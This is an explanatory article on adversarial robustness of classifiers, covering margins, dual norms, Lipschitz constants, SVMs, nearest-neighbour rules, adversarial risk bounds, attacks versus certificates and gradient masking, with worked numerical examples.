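# Margins, smoothness and robustness near the decision boundary: support vector machines, Lipschitz classifiers and nearest neighbours

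## What are a decision boundary, a margin and a Lipschitz constant?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or a digit from 0 to 9 to a scanned image. It is robust at an input if small changes to that input leave the predicted label unchanged. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each label, and it is more robust at an input deep inside a region than at one near the edge, because the deeper input can move further before its label changes. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, trace the concern with robustness to studies from 2014 and 2015 in which nearly imperceptible changes to images caused highly accurate classifiers to make mistakes. Later work found similar weaknesses in classifiers that recognise traffic signs, speakers and sentiment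 in text.

Some of the tools for studying that distance are much older, and their inventors wanted low error on new inputs that nobody has tampered with. *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) analysed the rule that copies the label of the closest known example. *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) introduced the method that became the support vector machine (SVM), and *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended it to data that no boundary of the chosen kind separates without error. The Lipschitz constant comes from general mathematics, where it bounds how fast a function can change.

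### Scores and boundaries

A binary classifier assigns each input one of two labels, written here as +1 and −1. Many binary classifiers compute a real-valued score f(x) from the input x, then predict +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Conventions differ on which label to predict when the score is exactly zero, but the choice doesn't matter. With more than two labels, the classifier computes one score per label and predicts the label with the highest score.

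The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted label changes, meaning that inputs with the other label lie arbitrarily close by. If the score f is continuous, it is zero everywhere on the boundary, because it cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero. It can also be zero at inputs that are not on the boundary. For example, f(x) = x² on the number line is zero at x = 0, but if zero counts as positive, every input gets the positive label and there is no boundary.

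A classifier has two kinds of margin at an input x with true label y. The functional margin is y f(x), the score times the true label, and it is positive when the prediction is correct. The input margin is the distance from x to the decision boundary, measured in input space. For example, if the score is f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ and the input (5, 0) has true label +1, the functional margin is 15. The boundary is the line 3x₁ = 4x₂, and its closest point to (5, 0) is (3.2, 2.4), so the input margin is 3.

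### Norms and dual norms

That figure of 3 is based on straight-line distance, but there are other ways to measure a movement. A norm is a rule for the length of a vector. For the vector (3, −4), the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, 7; the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, 5; and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute entry, 4. For an image, a limit on the l-infinity norm lets every pixel change a little, while a limit on the l1 norm caps the total change, which can all be in one pixel.

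The choice matters because each norm favours a different direction of movement. Suppose an adversary may move an input by one unit and wants to lower the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ as far as possible:

| Norm that limits the movement | Most damaging unit movement | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | (0, 1) | 4 |
| l2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| l-infinity | (−1, 1) | 7 |

Under l1 the adversary spends everything on the coordinate with the largest weight. Under l-infinity both coordinates can move by a full unit, and both do. The falls of 4, 5 and 7 are the l-infinity, l2 and l1 norms of the weight vector (3, −4), which is no accident. For a norm ‖·‖ on movements, the dual norm of a weight vector w is

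‖w‖\* = max { w·δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 },

the largest change in a linear score per unit of movement. The l1 and l-infinity norms are dual to each other, and l2 is dual to itself. It follows that |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖\* ‖δ‖ for every movement δ. The input (5, 0), with its score of 15, lies 3.75 from the boundary in l1, 3 in l2 and about 2.14 in l-infinity, so an input margin means little until one names the norm.

### Lipschitz constants

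A score function is Lipschitz with constant L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

*The* Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) loosely describes it as a bound on slope, meaning that an input change of size ε changes the output by at most L times ε. For a linear score w·x + b, the constant equals the dual norm of w, because the worst movements in the table attain the bound. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) accordingly measures perturbations in the norm with index p and labels the Lipschitz constant with q, the index of the dual norm.

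For many functions, the global constant is useless or does not exist. The score x² has no global constant on the whole number line, because between x and x + 1 it changes by 2x + 1, which exceeds any fixed L when x is large enough. But its slope never exceeds 8 within distance 1 of x = 3, and never exceeds 6.2 within distance 0.1. These bounds are local Lipschitz constants, for which the inequality only has to hold near a given input. *The robust way to stack and bag* (2022) describes both kinds and uses a radius r to limit the local one. The radius must be measured from a particular input, because if the inequality held with the same L for every pair of inputs within r of each other, anywhere in the space, adding up short steps along a straight line would give the global bound. A small perturbation stays within the neighbourhood of its starting point, so robustness at that point depends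 on the local constant.

A smooth score does not make the predicted label smooth. The score f(x) = x/1000 has a Lipschitz constant of only 0.001, yet its sign jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. The label has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it changes by 2 over an arbitrarily short distance. Zhang and colleagues see this as the difference between classification and regression (the prediction of a continuous quantity), because a small perturbation can flip a label but shifts a continuous prediction only a little. The score's Lipschitz constant does limit where the label can flip. If the score is 15 and falls by at most 5 per unit of distance, the input must move at least 3 units before the score reaches zero.

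Judging robustness requires both the functional margin and the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the score in the running example by ten gives 30x₁ − 40x₂, which has the same sign as the original score at every input, so the predictions and input margins don't change. The functional margin at (5, 0) rises from 15 to 150 and the l2 Lipschitz constant rises from 5 to 50, but their ratio is still 3. Anyone can get a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, or functional margins above 100, by rescaling, so either figure alone gives no information about robustness. Boser and colleagues faced the same arbitrary choice of scale when they looked for the best separating boundary, because infinitely many weight vectors, differing only in scale, described each boundary. To get a single answer, they had to fix either the length of the weight vector or its product with the margin.

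### Support vector machines and kernels

A linear SVM has the score f(x) = w·x + b, and training chooses the weights w and the offset b. Given training inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the standard modern version minimises

½ ‖w‖₂² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

The sum adds up the hinge loss of each training input, which is zero once the functional margin reaches 1 and increases linearly as the margin falls below that. A functional margin of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.6 even though the prediction is correct, and a functional margin of −1 gives a loss of 2. The first term penalises large weights, and the positive number C sets the trade-off between training error and weight size. Without the penalty, the threshold of 1 would be meaningless on separable data, because training could scale up w and b until every point reached it without moving the boundary. Points with functional margin exactly 1 lie at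 distance 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, so penalising large weights favours a wide gap. The solution depends only on the support vectors, which are the training inputs on the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. The weight vector is a weighted sum of them, and deleting any other training input does not move the boundary.

The earlier versions differ slightly from this one. Boser and colleagues mainly treated data that a boundary can separate perfectly. Cortes and Vapnik introduced a non-negative slack for each training point, the amount by which its functional margin falls short of 1, but in their main exposition they penalised the square of the total slack, whereas the formula above penalises the total itself. Boser and colleagues also claimed that the maximum-margin solution is robust to small changes in the classifier's parameters, rather than in its input.

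Kernels extend the method to curved boundaries. One maps each input x to a longer vector φ(x) of features and runs the linear SVM there. The features can be very numerous: Cortes and Vapnik count n(n + 3)/2 of them for quadratic boundaries in n dimensions, and estimate that polynomials of degree 4 or 5 in 200 dimensions may need a billion. But the resulting score,

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b,

involves the features only through the dot products K(u, v) = φ(u)·φ(v), and a formula can often supply those directly. For single numbers u and v, the kernel (uv + 1)² equals the dot product of (u², √2 u, 1) and (v², √2 v, 1), so nobody has to write the longer vectors down. The flat boundary u² = 1 in that feature space is the pair of points −1 and +1 on the original line. Another common choice, the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖u − v‖₂²/2σ²), is near 1 for inputs that are close together and near 0 for distant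 ones, which turns the score into a weighted vote among nearby support vectors. The length of the weight vector in feature space, which training still penalises, goes by the name of RKHS norm, after the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of functions that the kernel defines.

### Nearest neighbours and the best possible classifier

The k-nearest-neighbour rule has no trained weights. It stores the training data, finds the k stored inputs closest to x under some chosen distance, and predicts the majority label among them. With k = 1, it predicts the label of the closest input. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, find the idea in the *Book of Optics* by the eleventh-century scholar Alhazen, and date its mathematical analysis to two unpublished reports by Fix and Hodges in 1951 and 1952. We can also define a score for this rule as the share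 of the k neighbours with label +1, minus one half. This score changes in steps as neighbours enter and leave the set, so it is not continuous and has no Lipschitz bound wherever a step occurs.

To study how good such a rule can be, statisticians treat inputs and labels as random draws from a distribution, and write the labels as 1 and 0. The regression function η(x) is the probability that the label is 1 given the input x. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 where η(x) is at least one half and 0 elsewhere, so its decision boundary generally lies where η crosses one half. No classifier has a lower ordinary error, which is the error on unperturbed inputs. Chen and Shah's proof considers one input at a time. Predicting 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x) and predicting 0 is wrong with probability η(x), so choosing the worse prediction raises the probability of error by |2η(x) − 1|. Where η(x)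 = 0.7, for example, the Bayes classifier errs 30% of the time, and any classifier that disagrees with it there errs 70% of the time.

Cover and Hart compared the nearest-neighbour rule with that optimum. As the training set grows, the nearest neighbour of x gets so close to x that its label is in effect a second, independent draw with the same η(x). The two labels disagree with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)), which is 0.42 where η(x) = 0.7. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, state the general result that, under mild conditions, the expected error of the one-neighbour rule tends to the average of this quantity, which is at most twice the Bayes error. If the number of neighbours, k, grows without limit but more slowly than the number of training points, the error tends to the Bayes error.

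Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) point out in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* that a smooth η and a smooth boundary are separate properties. If η jumps from 0 to 1 across a straight line, the boundary is smooth but η is not continuous. If η(x) = ½ + ¼x₁x₂ on the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, η has derivatives of every order, but its boundary is a cross with four corners at the centre.

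### Three things called "margin"

For a linear SVM, "margin" usually means the input margin of the closest training points. Boser and colleagues define it as 1/‖w‖₂, the distance from the boundary to one side, while Cortes and Vapnik define it as 2/‖w‖₂, the full gap between the classes. Below, a margin is always the distance from a point to the boundary. With a kernel, the same formula gives the feature-space margin, which is the distance to the flat boundary in the space of the vectors φ(x). This distance need not resemble any distance between the inputs.

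Statisticians use the word for something that is not a distance at all. The "margin assumption" of Audibert and Tsybakov, which they also call the low-noise assumption, requires constants C and α such that

P(0 < |η(X) − ½| ≤ t) ≤ C t^α for every t > 0.

The condition limits how often an input's label is nearly a coin toss. If X is uniform between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, then η(X) is within t of one half with probability 2t for t up to one half, so the condition holds with α = 1. Larger values of α mean fewer inputs with doubtful labels. Zhang and colleagues drop the "0 <", which also rules out a positive probability that η(X) is exactly one half. Neither version keeps inputs away from the boundary. For example, let η be 0 to the left of x = ½ and 1 to the right, with X still uniform. The labels then have no noise and the condition holds for every α, but inputs lie arbitrarily close to the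 boundary, and an arbitrarily small push can change the label the Bayes classifier gives them. From here on, "low-noise condition" refers to this assumption, and "margin" appears with "functional", "input" or "feature-space" wherever its meaning could be unclear.

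## How is a classifier's robustness to small input changes measured?

Measurement starts with a single input. Write h(x) for the label that a classifier predicts at x, to keep it apart from the score f(x). Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, define the robustness radius at x as the shortest distance from x to an input with a different predicted label:

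ρ(h, x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : h(x′) ≠ h(x) }.

The formula uses an infimum instead of a minimum because there may be no closest input with a different label, only inputs whose distances from x approach a limit. The formula does not include the true label, so a wrong prediction also has a robustness radius. If inputs can move anywhere in the space, the robustness radius equals the input margin, because any straight path from x to an input with a different label must cross the decision boundary.

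### From one input to a distribution

Only a constant classifier has a positive radius at every possible input. Suppose a classifier predicts +1 at a and −1 at b. On the straight line from a to b there is a point where the label first stops being +1. Whichever label that point has, inputs with the opposite label lie arbitrarily close to it, so its radius is zero. Every classifier that uses both labels has such points, so what matters is how often real inputs fall near them.

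Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri accordingly judge robustness on inputs drawn from the data distribution. Their robustness at radius r is the probability that a random input X has ρ(h, X) ≥ r. A constant classifier still scores 100% on this measure, however many labels it gets wrong. They therefore add a second measure, astuteness, which also requires the prediction to match the true label Y:

astuteness at r = P( ρ(h, X) ≥ r and h(X) = Y ).

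Most later papers call this robust accuracy. A constant classifier's robust accuracy is just the share of inputs that carry its label.

### Adversarial risk and its two parts

Adversarial risk counts the failures instead. It is the probability that some input within distance r of X gets a label other than Y:

L_r(h) = P( h(x′) ≠ Y for some x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ r ).

This is one minus robust accuracy, except that the two definitions can differ on an input whose radius is exactly r. At r = 0, it is the ordinary error.

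An input can contribute to adversarial risk in two ways. Either the prediction was wrong before anyone moved the input, or it was right and an allowed movement changes it. No input belongs to both groups, so

adversarial risk = ordinary error + P( correct but flippable ).

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the last term the boundary error. Zhang, Peng and Yang, in their 2026 preprint, use a slightly different quantity, the boundary susceptibility probability B_r(h), which is the probability that an allowed movement changes the predicted label, whether or not the prediction was correct. Calculating it requires knowing the classifier's regions and the distribution of inputs, but not the true labels.

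For example, suppose a classifier labels four of five inputs correctly, with robustness radii 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 1.0, and mislabels the fifth, which has radius 0.3.

| Perturbation size | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Adversarial risk | Correct but flippable | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

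With input changes of size 0.1, only the prediction for the input with radius 0.05 can flip. At size 0.4, the predictions for the inputs with radii 0.2 and 0.05 can flip, and so can the one for the misclassified input. Flipping that last prediction adds no error, since it was already wrong, but it raises susceptibility to 60%. Adding that 60% to the ordinary error of 20% gives 80%, which overstates the true adversarial risk of 60%.

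All of these definitions compare the prediction for the moved input with the label of the original one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an example where this matters a great deal. Inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between consecutive stripes of width ε. The Bayes classifier makes no ordinary errors, but if the adversary can move inputs by ε, every input can reach the next stripe, and the adversarial risk is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the positive label has an ordinary error of 50% and an adversarial risk that is also 50%. They present this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which it is under this definition. But the Bayes classifier still predicts the true label of the moved input, and is counted as wrong only because the definition keeps the old label. Adversarial risk is therefore a sensible target only when r is small enough that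 the true label should stay the same after the movement. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, similarly treats the set of allowed movements as an explicit assumption about the adversary, and warns that it is not a complete theory of which images look alike to people.

### Bounding adversarial risk by susceptibility

Some error is unavoidable when labels are noisy, so theorists often subtract the error of the Bayes classifier h\*. The ordinary excess risk is E₀(h) = L₀(h) − L₀(h\*), and the adversarial excess risk is E_r(h) = L_r(h) − L₀(h\*). Both subtract the Bayes classifier's *ordinary* error, so E_r(h) includes any extra error that perturbations make unavoidable. In the striped example, the constant classifier has an adversarial excess risk of 50%, which is the lowest possible.

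Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that for every classifier, every distribution and every r,

½ ( E₀(h) + B_r(h) ) ≤ E_r(h) ≤ E₀(h) + B_r(h).

The proof works one input x at a time. Let Δ = |η(x) − ½|, where η(x) is the probability that the label is 1. The Bayes classifier h\* errs at x with probability ½ − Δ. As in Chen and Shah's proof, the ordinary excess at x is 2Δ if h disagrees with h\* and 0 otherwise.

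Suppose first that no allowed movement changes the prediction at x. Then the adversarial excess equals the ordinary excess and the susceptibility at x is 0, so both inequalities hold.

If an allowed movement does change the prediction, both labels are within reach. Whichever label is true, the adversary can pick an input that the classifier gives the other label. The adversarial error at x is therefore 1, and the excess is 1 − (½ − Δ) = ½ + Δ. Susceptibility at x is also 1. The lower bound is half the ordinary excess, plus ½, which is at most Δ + ½. The upper bound is the ordinary excess plus 1, which is at least 1, and ½ + Δ is at most 1 because Δ is at most ½. Averaging over x finishes the proof.

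Neither constant can be improved. If both labels are equally likely at a flippable input, then Δ = 0, the ordinary excess is 0 and the adversarial excess is ½, which equals the lower bound. If the label is certain and the classifier predicts it correctly, the adversarial excess is 1, which equals the upper bound. For the five inputs above, treated as the whole distribution with noise-free labels, the bounds at size 0.4 put the adversarial risk between 40% and 80%, and the actual risk is 60%.

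The bound that replaces the exact 2019 split is loose by up to a factor of two, but susceptibility separates the geometry of the decision regions from the noise in the labels. Zhang, Peng and Yang need that separation to work out how fast the best achievable risk falls as the amount of data grows.

### Attacks and certificates

All of these quantities depend on the robustness radius, which is rarely known. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, note that computing it exactly is intractable for deep neural networks. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri point out that measuring astuteness directly requires a way to certify a lower bound on the radius. In their experiments, they approximate astuteness by resistance to standard attacks.

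An attack searches for a movement that changes the label. If it finds one of length 0.35, the radius is at most 0.35, but it may be much less, because a better search might find a shorter movement. Attacks can therefore overestimate the radius, while certificates can underestimate it. Zhao describes the usual way to construct a certificate for neural networks, which is to compute a set guaranteed to contain all the scores the network can produce for inputs within distance r. This set is larger than the exact set of possible scores but easier to handle. If the predicted label has the highest score everywhere in the larger set, no movement of length up to r can change the label. If it doesn't, the failure may come from scores that the network can never produce, so the certified distance is often too short.

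Nearest-neighbour classifiers are among the few for which both errors can be measured, because their exact radius is computable. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) computed this radius for the one-neighbour rule on 100 correctly classified test images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). They then ran a certificate and several attacks on the same images. Every attack listed here succeeded on every image, and the figures are average l2 distances.

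| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 1.370 | 1.073 |
| Exact radius | 1.491 | 1.128 |
| Attack on a smooth substitute for the classifier | 1.616 | 1.264 |
| Attack that moves towards a nearby image of another class | 1.851 | 1.446 |
| Attack that moves towards the average image of another class | 4.561 | 4.179 |

The certificate's distance is about 8% too low on MNIST. The crudest attack's distance is too high by a factor of three, even though the attack always changed the label. A 100% success rate therefore doesn't show that an attack's distances are accurate.

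Without the exact row, we would know only that the average radius on MNIST lies between 1.370 and the best attack's figure. Certificates and attacks also bound robust accuracy. The share of inputs that are correctly classified and certified up to size r is a lower bound, and the share that are correctly classified and survive an attack of size r is an upper bound. Suppose the input with radius 0.2 in the earlier example has a certificate of 0.08 and the best known attack on it has length 0.35. At size 0.1, the certificate is too small and the attack fails, so the input counts as a failure in the lower bound and a success in the upper one. The gap between the bounds is the remaining uncertainty about robust accuracy, and its size doesn't indicate whether a better attack or a better certificate would close it.

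For neural networks that gap can be very large. In the same 2019 study, a small convolutional network on MNIST had an ordinary error of 1.07%. When every pixel could change by up to 0.1, attacks raised the error to 81.68%, and the certificate could not guarantee robustness for any image. The network's robust accuracy was therefore between 0% and about 18%. For the one-neighbour rule, both bounds on the error were 27.06%. Wang, Liu and colleagues do not conclude that nearest neighbours are the better model, because nearest neighbours have a high ordinary error on harder images. Certification methods have developed since, but in 2026 Zhao still described certificates as often conservative and exact verification of common networks as computationally hard.

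### When a failed attack means little

Most attacks on neural networks use gradients. The gradient of the training loss at x shows which small change to x would raise the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, takes a step based on that gradient, moves the result back within distance r of the original input if it has gone further, and repeats. Zhao advises using several random starts, because a single failed attempt is not evidence of robustness.

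Even repeated attacks can fail on a classifier that is not robust. For example, replacing a classifier's score f(x) with the sign of f(x) leaves every prediction and robustness radius unchanged, but makes the score flat except at the boundary, where it jumps. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows it never leaves its starting point, and the classifier wrongly appears perfectly robust to that attack. This is an example of *gradient masking*, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines as the situation in which a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples. The paper objects that defences built on gradient masking exploit a weakness of some attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Randomness at prediction time can have a similar effect, as can gradients that are too small or too large to compute with.

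The problem was once widespread. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks designed to work around the masking could circumvent such defences.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists several properties of a model whose gradients are informative. Attacks with many steps should succeed more often than attacks with one, attacks that use gradients should succeed more often than attacks that don't, and an attack with no limit on distance should always succeed. These checks can reveal a bad evaluation, but a model can pass them and still have been badly evaluated. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*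 (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample to the common practice of treating five such checks as a sufficient test.

Another check is to compare different attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues tested a range of robustly trained networks, using an attack that searches for the closest boundary point to estimate the radius of 10,000 test images. They compared the share of images that were classified correctly and had an estimated radius above 8/255 in the l-infinity norm with robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points on average. This is some evidence that the first attack finds short perturbations reliably, but both figures are still upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, because two attacks can miss the same perturbation.

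Ngnawé and colleagues also tested an indicator that takes much less computation, the gap between a network's two highest scores. Like the functional margin, this gap depends on the scale of the scores, so it cannot be used as a distance. It can still rank inputs within one network. For most of the robustly trained networks, this ranking agreed well with the ranking by attack distance, with a correlation of up to 0.86. Two networks were exceptions, so the gap needs to be checked against attacks on each new model.

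### Minimum, average and median distance

Robust accuracy depends on the perturbation size, but researchers often want one number for the whole classifier. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, compare two candidates, the minimum and the average distance to the boundary. They count the distance as negative when the prediction is wrong. The five inputs from the earlier example then have distances 0.5, 0.2, 0.05, 1.0 and −0.3, with a minimum of −0.3, an average of 0.29 and a median of 0.2.

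The minimum depends only on the input closest to the boundary, and the other four could move much farther away without changing it. The median is the perturbation size at which robust accuracy drops through 50%. Here robust accuracy is 60% just below 0.2 and 40% just above. The average uses every input. If wrong predictions count as zero instead of negative, it equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, which is 0.35 for these five inputs. However, the average is sensitive to inputs that are already far from the boundary. Moving the farthest input from 1.0 to 10 would raise the area to 2.15 without changing robust accuracy at 0.1 or 0.4.

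On separable data, a linear SVM maximises the minimum distance from the training points to the boundary. Wu and Yu argue that the average distance is a better indicator of robustness, and that ordinary training reduces it. In their cleanest experiment, they trained logistic regression, another linear classifier, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. A 2018 theorem by Soudry, Hoffer and Srebro implies that gradient descent on separable data like this converges to the SVM's boundary, and the minimum distance did rise towards the SVM's value. But the average fell sharply within a few passes through the data and kept falling, because most images ended up closer to the boundary. Wu and Yu saw the same pattern in larger models, so they added a term to the training objective that rewards a larger average. In a network with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, this raised the estimated average from 0.17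 to 0.54 and accuracy under an l2 attack of size 0.2 from 26.67% to 42.81%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 54.04% to 50.36%.

Wu and Yu's results for deeper networks are harder to interpret. For a standard convolutional network on MNIST, they estimated an average distance to the boundary of 1.01, yet 87.52% of the images survived an attack of size 2. If the average were 1.01, no more than about half of the images could lie further than 2 from the boundary, so either the estimated distances are too low or the attack missed many perturbations. Both are possible, because Wu and Yu calculated the distances from a Lipschitz bound, which tends to make them too low, but estimated the Lipschitz constant from random samples, which tends to raise them. A different training method raised the average distance to 1.34 but cut survival at size 2 to 26.96%. These experiments support using the average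 distance as an indicator of robustness for simple models, but its value for deep ones remains unclear.

An example in *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers* (Olfat and Aswani, 2018) shows why no single summary can settle which classifier is more robust. Half of the positive inputs are at (10, 0), a quarter at (1, 2) and a quarter at (1, −2), and the negative inputs are their mirror images through the origin. Suppose the training sample happens to contain no input at (1, −2) or its mirror image. A linear SVM with its boundary through the origin then learns weights (1/5, 2/5). Olfat and Aswani add a reward for the average functional margin, and the SVM's penalty on large weights limits the reward's effect. With a suitable reward, the weights become (11/15, 2/15). On the training points, the SVM has the larger minimum distance to the boundary, 2.24 against 1.34, and the modified classifier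 has the larger average distance, 5.59 against 3.35. The two classifiers' robust accuracy on the full distribution is as follows.

| Perturbation size (l2) | SVM | SVM with average-margin reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 50% |

The SVM misclassifies the inputs that were not in its training set, so its robust accuracy starts below the other classifier's. It is higher at size 2, where the SVM's larger minimum distance protects the inputs at (1, 2), and lower again at size 5. The average is higher for the classifier that does better over most of the range, which is a fair reason to prefer the average to the minimum. But the SVM is the better choice for someone who expects perturbations of size 2, and only the full curve of robust accuracy shows this.

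### Other meanings of "robust"

Much of the literature on "robust" SVMs concerns corrupt training data rather than small changes to a test input. Olfat and Aswani's survey includes methods that cap the hinge loss so that one badly misplaced training point cannot dominate the fit, remove outliers altogether, or tolerate wrong training labels. These methods belong to robust statistics, which studies how much such corruption changes the fitted model. One of its tools is the influence function, which estimates how the model would shift if a single training example had slightly more weight. Zhao separates the two problems by whether the adversary acts before or after training, and warns that a defence against one need not help with the other. Removing outliers doesn't certify that small changes to a test input will leave its predicted class unchanged, and training a model to resist perturbed inputs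 may leave a pattern deliberately planted in the training data undetected.

Stability to deleting a training point is a different property from robustness, and neither implies the other. Deleting any point that is not a support vector leaves an SVM unchanged, whether its robustness radii are large or tiny. A rule that uses the same boundary regardless of its training data is perfectly stable, even if that boundary passes within 0.001 of most inputs. Conversely, suppose all inputs are at −1 or +1 on the number line, and a rule puts the boundary at zero and uses only the first training example to determine which side is positive. Every input has a robustness radius of 1, but changing that example's label reverses every prediction.

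## How far must an input move to cross a linear SVM's boundary?

For a linear SVM, nobody needs an attack or a certificate, because a short formula gives the exact robustness radius. Suppose an input x with score f(x) = w·x + b moves by δ. The score changes by w·δ, so x reaches the boundary when w·δ = −f(x). By the dual-norm inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖\* ‖δ‖, so any movement that reaches the boundary has length at least |f(x)|/‖w‖\*. One movement attains this. Let u be the movement of length 1 that raises the score most, so that w·u = ‖w‖\*. Moving x by −(f(x)/‖w‖\*) u brings the score to exactly zero. Therefore

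distance from x to the boundary = |f(x)| / ‖w‖\*.

This distance is also the robustness radius, and Zhao calls it a normalised margin. For a correct prediction, it equals the functional margin divided by the score's Lipschitz constant.

With w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the input x = (3, 4) has a score of 9 + 16 − 5 = 20.

| Norm | Dual norm of w | Distance | Shortest move | Boundary point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
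| l1 | 4 | 5 | (0, −5) | (3, −1) |
| l2 | 5 | 4 | (−2.4, −3.2) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| l-infinity | 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (−20/7, −20/7) | (1/7, 8/7) |

In l2 the shortest move is perpendicular to the boundary. In all three norms, the direction of the shortest move is the same for every input with a positive score, so an adversary who knows the weights can compute one perturbation and add it to all those inputs.

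The formula also gives the adversarial risk. *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Dohmatob, 2024) rescales the weights so that ‖w‖\* = 1, and the adversarial risk at perturbation size ε is then P(Y f(X) ≤ ε). The distribution of the functional margin Y f(X) therefore determines robust accuracy at every perturbation size.

### Making the smallest distance as large as possible

Suppose that a flat boundary can separate the training data. The hard-margin SVM chooses w and b to maximise the smallest l2 distance from a training input to the boundary:

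maximise minᵢ yᵢ (w·xᵢ + b) / ‖w‖₂.

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't change the fraction, so we can choose the scale at which the smallest functional margin is 1. The smallest distance is then 1/‖w‖₂, and making it as large as possible means making ‖w‖₂ as small as possible:

minimise ½ ‖w‖₂² subject to yᵢ (w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

At the solution, at least one training input has a functional margin of exactly 1, because otherwise we could shrink w and b further. The square and the factor of ½ make the problem easier to solve without changing the solution.

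The same derivation works for perturbations in any norm, not only l2. The boundary farthest from its nearest training input, measured in that norm, is the one whose weights have the smallest dual norm. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, take this result from earlier work on robust optimisation. They call the solution the maximally robust classifier because it withstands the largest perturbations while still classifying every training input correctly.

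### What the soft margin gives up

The soft-margin SVM penalises the hinge loss instead of enforcing the constraints. This gives up the guarantee for every training input, but other inputs can end up further from the boundary. For example, a training set might have ten positive inputs at 2 on the number line, ten negative ones at −2, and one more positive one at −1. The hard-margin boundary is at −1.5, only 0.5 from eleven of the inputs. With C = 0.1, the soft-margin boundary is at 0. It misclassifies the input at −1, but the other twenty inputs are all at distance 2. If inputs can move by 1, robust accuracy on the training set is 10/21 for the hard margin and 20/21 for the soft margin.

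The quantity 1/‖w‖₂ is also no longer guaranteed to be the smallest distance from a training input to the boundary. It is still half the width of the band in which scores lie between −1 and 1, but training inputs can now lie inside that band. As C approaches zero with the training inputs fixed, the weights shrink towards zero and the band becomes arbitrarily wide.

### Why a wide gap guarantees nothing at a new input

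Even the hard-margin guarantee covers only the training inputs. A new input can fall inside the gap between the classes. If it lies 0.001 from the boundary, its robustness radius is 0.001, no matter how wide the gap is.

In high dimensions, most new inputs can fall in the gap. Suppose each of n training inputs has d − 1 coordinates of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, unrelated to the labels. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) shows that a boundary based only on these coordinates can separate the training data, with the nearest training input about σ√((d − 1)/n) away. With 100 training inputs, 10,000 noise coordinates and σ = 1, that distance is between 8.7 and 11.3 with a probability of at least 97%. But a new input's distance from this boundary is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so about 95% of new inputs lie within 2 of the boundary, and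 half of the predictions for new inputs are wrong.

With enough data, a wide gap on the training set implies a low average error on new inputs, but it doesn't certify any particular input. The distance formula can certify a new input, because anyone with the weights can use it to compute that input's radius.

### A large l2 distance can be a small l-infinity distance

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If a linear classifier gives every pixel a weight of 1/28, then ‖w‖₂ = 1, and an image with a score of 1 is at an l2 distance of 1 from the boundary. But the l1 norm of the weights is 784/28 = 28, so the image's l-infinity distance is only 1/28, or about 0.036. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by about nine steps on the usual 0 to 255 grey scale is enough to reach the boundary. If the classifier instead had a single non-zero weight of 1, both distances would be 1.

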